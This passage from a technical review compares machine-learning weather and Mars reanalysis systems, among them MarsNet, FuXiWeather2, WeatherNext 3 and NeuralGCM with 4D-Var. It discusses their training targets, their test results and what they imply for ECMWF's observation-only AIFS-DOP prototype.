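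Calibration helped MarsNet in both tests. Its developers had corrected the orbiters' temperatures to agree with radio occultations that the same spacecraft made in other seasons, and had used Curiosity's pressures from the previous Martian year to set the model's seasonal and daily cycles. Using observations to remove steady errors is a benefit of the method, but it makes the scores weaker evidence of how well MarsNet follows day-to-day weather.

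Without new observations, MarsNet's maps gradually return to the average for the place, season and time of day. A physical model would keep producing weather, but that weather would be increasingly unrelated to what happened. If real pressure-surface heights typically differ from the average by 100 m, a map of the average has a typical error of 100 m, while a realistic map of unrelated weather has a typical error of √(100² + 100²), or 141 m. The average is more accurate, but it makes the atmosphere look calmer than it is.

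Like MarsNet, GraphDOP returns to an average where it lacks observations. When it received data from only two satellites, its maps became almost featureless outside the areas those satellites observed. MarsNet's developers built this behaviour into the model, whereas GraphDOP learned it through training with a squared-error loss. ECMWF's prototype probably has the same tendency.

In a long reanalysis, this could create a false trend in storminess. With the recovery rates from the earlier temperature example, 80% in 1985 and 95% in 2020, highs and lows would appear to have grown 19% stronger even if the climate had not changed. This would not show up in ECMWF's published storm-track maps, which cover only 2002 to 2021. Comparing maps for 1981 to 2000 with ERA5 in the same way would be a useful check.

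*MarsNet* also reports that much of the model's temperature skill was present before training. That skill appears to come from the model's built-in structure and from tables fitted to observations, including the average climate. Training mainly improved the surface pressures and made the dust somewhat less accurate. This finding does not apply directly to AIFS-DOP, a more general network that must learn nearly everything through training. But it shows why a reanalysis needs to be compared with a simple average for the date. A typical wind error of 3 m/s is impressive where the average is wrong by 10 m/s, but not where it is wrong by 4 m/s.

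### Training on observations and reanalysis together

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FuXiWeather2*, combine the two sources in one loss:

L = L_state + L_obs

The first term measures the difference from ERA5 in every grid cell. The second measures the difference from observations by balloons, weather stations, ships and buoys, and counts only cells that have an observation. Xu and colleagues include ERA5 because its fields are physically balanced and cover the cells without observations. They add direct observations because ERA5 has significant errors near the surface. The weight on observations is therefore 0.2 at the surface, but only 0.02 above the 500 hPa level.

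Once trained, FuXiWeather2 runs without ERA5 or any other analysis. It makes a six-hour forecast and corrects it with satellite data and direct measurements, some taken up to five hours after the analysis time. To train it to use instruments with short records, the developers used ERA5 to simulate what those instruments would have measured in earlier years. ECMWF could use this method to train AIFS-DOP to use data from a short-lived satellite, but the simulated readings would contain ERA5's errors.

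Xu and colleagues tested the analyses from July 2023 to June 2024 against commercial radio occultation data that none of the compared systems had used. Below the 300 hPa level, about 9 km up, FuXiWeather2 had smaller errors than ERA5 and the analyses behind ECMWF's and NOAA's operational forecasts. This is a clear result on independent data, but it concerns refractivity, the degree to which air bends a radio signal:

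N = 77.6 P/T + 3.73 × 10⁵ e/T²

Here P is pressure and e is the vapour pressure of water, both in hPa, and T is temperature in kelvin. At 850 hPa, with a temperature of 283 K and a vapour pressure of 8 hPa, a 10% error in humidity changes N by 1.4%, while a 1 K error in temperature changes it by only 0.4%. Much of FuXiWeather2's advantage in the lower atmosphere could therefore come from more accurate humidity, and the test does not measure wind.

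The developers also started the same forecasting model from FuXiWeather2's analyses and from ERA5's, so any difference in the 12-hour forecasts must come from the starting states. Forecasts from FuXiWeather2's analyses matched direct measurements better at the surface and below the 850 hPa level. ECMWF could run the same experiment with AIFS-DOP's analyses to show how much of AI-DOP's disadvantage after 36 hours comes from its starting state.

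At higher levels, FuXiWeather2's 12-hour forecasts had larger errors than ECMWF's. Xu and colleagues suggest that it used too few upper-air observations and note that it had no winds from cloud tracking. The prototype's upper-level wind errors were close to ERA5's, so systems that learn from observations don't always have weak upper-air results. If the prototype used cloud-tracked winds, as ECMWF's real-time system does, those winds may partly explain why its errors were close to ERA5's.

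*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google forecasting model that depends more heavily on physical models. Each forecast starts from two ECMWF-based maps of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and twelve hourly images from geostationary satellites. The training targets include ERA5, ECMWF's operational data, satellite images, rainfall estimates, hurricane records and station measurements.

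Rasp and colleagues withheld 5% of the land stations from training and used them to test forecasts for 2024. For near-surface temperature at short range, WeatherNext 3 scored up to 30% better than its predecessor, which learned from analyses and hurricane records but not from stations, and up to 40% better than ECMWF's physical ensemble. Errors were only a few per cent larger at the withheld stations than at those used in training. What the model learned from stations therefore works at other sites, at least where stations are common.

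The system built by Rasp and colleagues worked badly where stations were rare, with strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas. For each hour, they added 2,000 artificial stations at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. This greatly reduced the biases without worsening the scores at withheld stations.

ECMWF's prototype could likewise have small errors at independent stations and still be badly wrong in places without stations. Its satellite data may make it less vulnerable to this problem. But if it has similar biases, ECMWF could not correct them with artificial stations from ERA5 without making the prototype dependent on reanalysis.

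### A reanalysis from surface pressure alone

A third approach keeps an explicit forecast model and uses machine-learning tools to fit it to observations. In *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model*, Hakim, Whitaker and colleagues (2026) used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for large-scale flow with neural networks for smaller processes. The model is differentiable, so software can automatically calculate how a small change in the starting state would alter every later prediction. Conventional 4D-Var needs separately written code for this calculation.

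The researchers searched for the starting state that minimises

J = Σ (yₖ − H(xₖ))ᵀ R⁻¹ (yₖ − H(xₖ)) + P

where yₖ holds the pressure observations at time k, xₖ is the model state at that time, and H and R have the same roles as in ERA5's 4D-Var. P penalises unrealistically fast changes at the start. The formula leaves out the background term, so nobody has to specify the matrix B. In its place, the researchers rely on a longer window. Many starting states fit 12 hours of pressure readings, but far fewer lead to the right pressures for four days.

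The analyses cover three months from 1 January 2015 at six-hour intervals, and each uses 6,000 to 12,000 surface pressure readings. They were compared with the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, a NOAA dataset made with a physical model from the same observations. The table gives the typical difference from ERA5 in the height of the 500 hPa level north of 20° N.

| Analysis | Difference from ERA5 |
| --- | --- |
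| Twentieth Century Reanalysis, version 3 | 23.9 m |
| Four-day window, without later observations | 14.7 m |
| Four-day window, with three days of later observations | 10.7 m |

The new method did better even without later observations and on a much coarser grid. However, ERA5 is not an independent reference, because NeuralGCM learned from reanalysis data and the experiment took its sea-surface temperatures and sea ice from ERA5. The new method may therefore share ERA5's typical climate, which the older reanalysis does not. This is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the Twentieth Century Reanalysis had a constant offset of 10 m from ERA5, removing it would reduce its difference from ERA5 only from 23.9 m to √(23.9² − 10²), or 21.7 m. Balloon measurements from 2015 would be a better test, since neither system assimilated them.

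In the last two rows of the table, later observations reduced the difference by 27%, which indicates how much AIFS-DOP might gain from them. The gain would probably be smaller for a system that also uses satellites and balloons, because later observations would add less new information. Hakim and colleagues also cite earlier research that found ECMWF's operational analyses retain effectively nothing from observations more than three days old. By that measure, extending AIFS-DOP's 30-hour input to three days would recover almost all the older information it now misses.

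This accuracy requires more computing than a few passes through a trained network. Each analysis with a four-day window took 50 rounds of four to five seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, the prototype's 61,360 analyses would take between 140 and 180 days on a single processor, although parallel streams would shorten this. The method has also been applied to only one northern winter, so it has not yet been tested through a change in the observing network.

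### The case for each kind of training

Each system faced a different test, so their scores do not form a ranking.

| System | Main inputs | Training target | Main test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OCELOT | Satellites and direct measurements | Later observations | Observations from 2025 |
| Earth-o1 | Satellites and direct measurements | Hidden observations | Surface stations |
| MarsNet | Mars orbiters and rovers | Observations not yet used | Withheld temperatures and pressures |
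| FuXiWeather2 | Satellites and direct measurements | ERA5 and direct measurements | Radio occultation, 2023–24 |
| WeatherNext 3 | ECMWF data and satellite images | Reanalysis, analyses and observations | Withheld stations in 2024 |
| NeuralGCM with 4D-Var | Surface pressure | Reanalysis | ERA5, January–March 2015 |

Supporters of training on observations alone argue that training on a reanalysis limits what a network can learn from observations. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* notes that weather centres thin their data heavily and discard some observations in weather conditions that do not suit their error estimates. A network trained to match the resulting maps is unlikely to learn to use the information they leave out. New instruments can make this worse, because their readings may contradict the reanalysis the network is trained to reproduce.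 If the network is trained on observations alone, developers can add an instrument and let the network learn what its readings contribute. ECMWF slides describe the eventual goal as a forecasting system that depends only on observations.

Supporters of hybrids regard ERA5 as too useful to give up. Rasp and colleagues call physics-based analyses an ideal training set because they have no gaps, and see adding observations as a way to correct the analyses' errors and get the "best of both worlds". Forecasting results also support hybrids. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) states that models trained on reanalysis have already overtaken operational physical forecasts, while global models trained only on observations still lag well behind. GraphDOP's surface scores are an exception, but its upper-air forecasts lag well behind after the first day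 or two. ECMWF has not chosen between the two approaches. In the same slides, it describes hybrids as already promising and expects them to benefit from what it learns about observations through AI-DOP.

Hybrids currently have the stronger case for forecasting, because users care about accuracy and not where it came from. A reanalysis meant as a check on ERA5 also needs to be independent of it. FuXiWeather2 learned its upper-air fields mostly from ERA5, so agreement between the two at those levels is weak evidence that either is right.

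ECMWF could measure how much accuracy its AIFS-DOP prototype loses by learning from observations alone. It would train a second version with an ERA5 term in the loss, keep the grid, observations and training years the same, and score both versions against withheld measurements.
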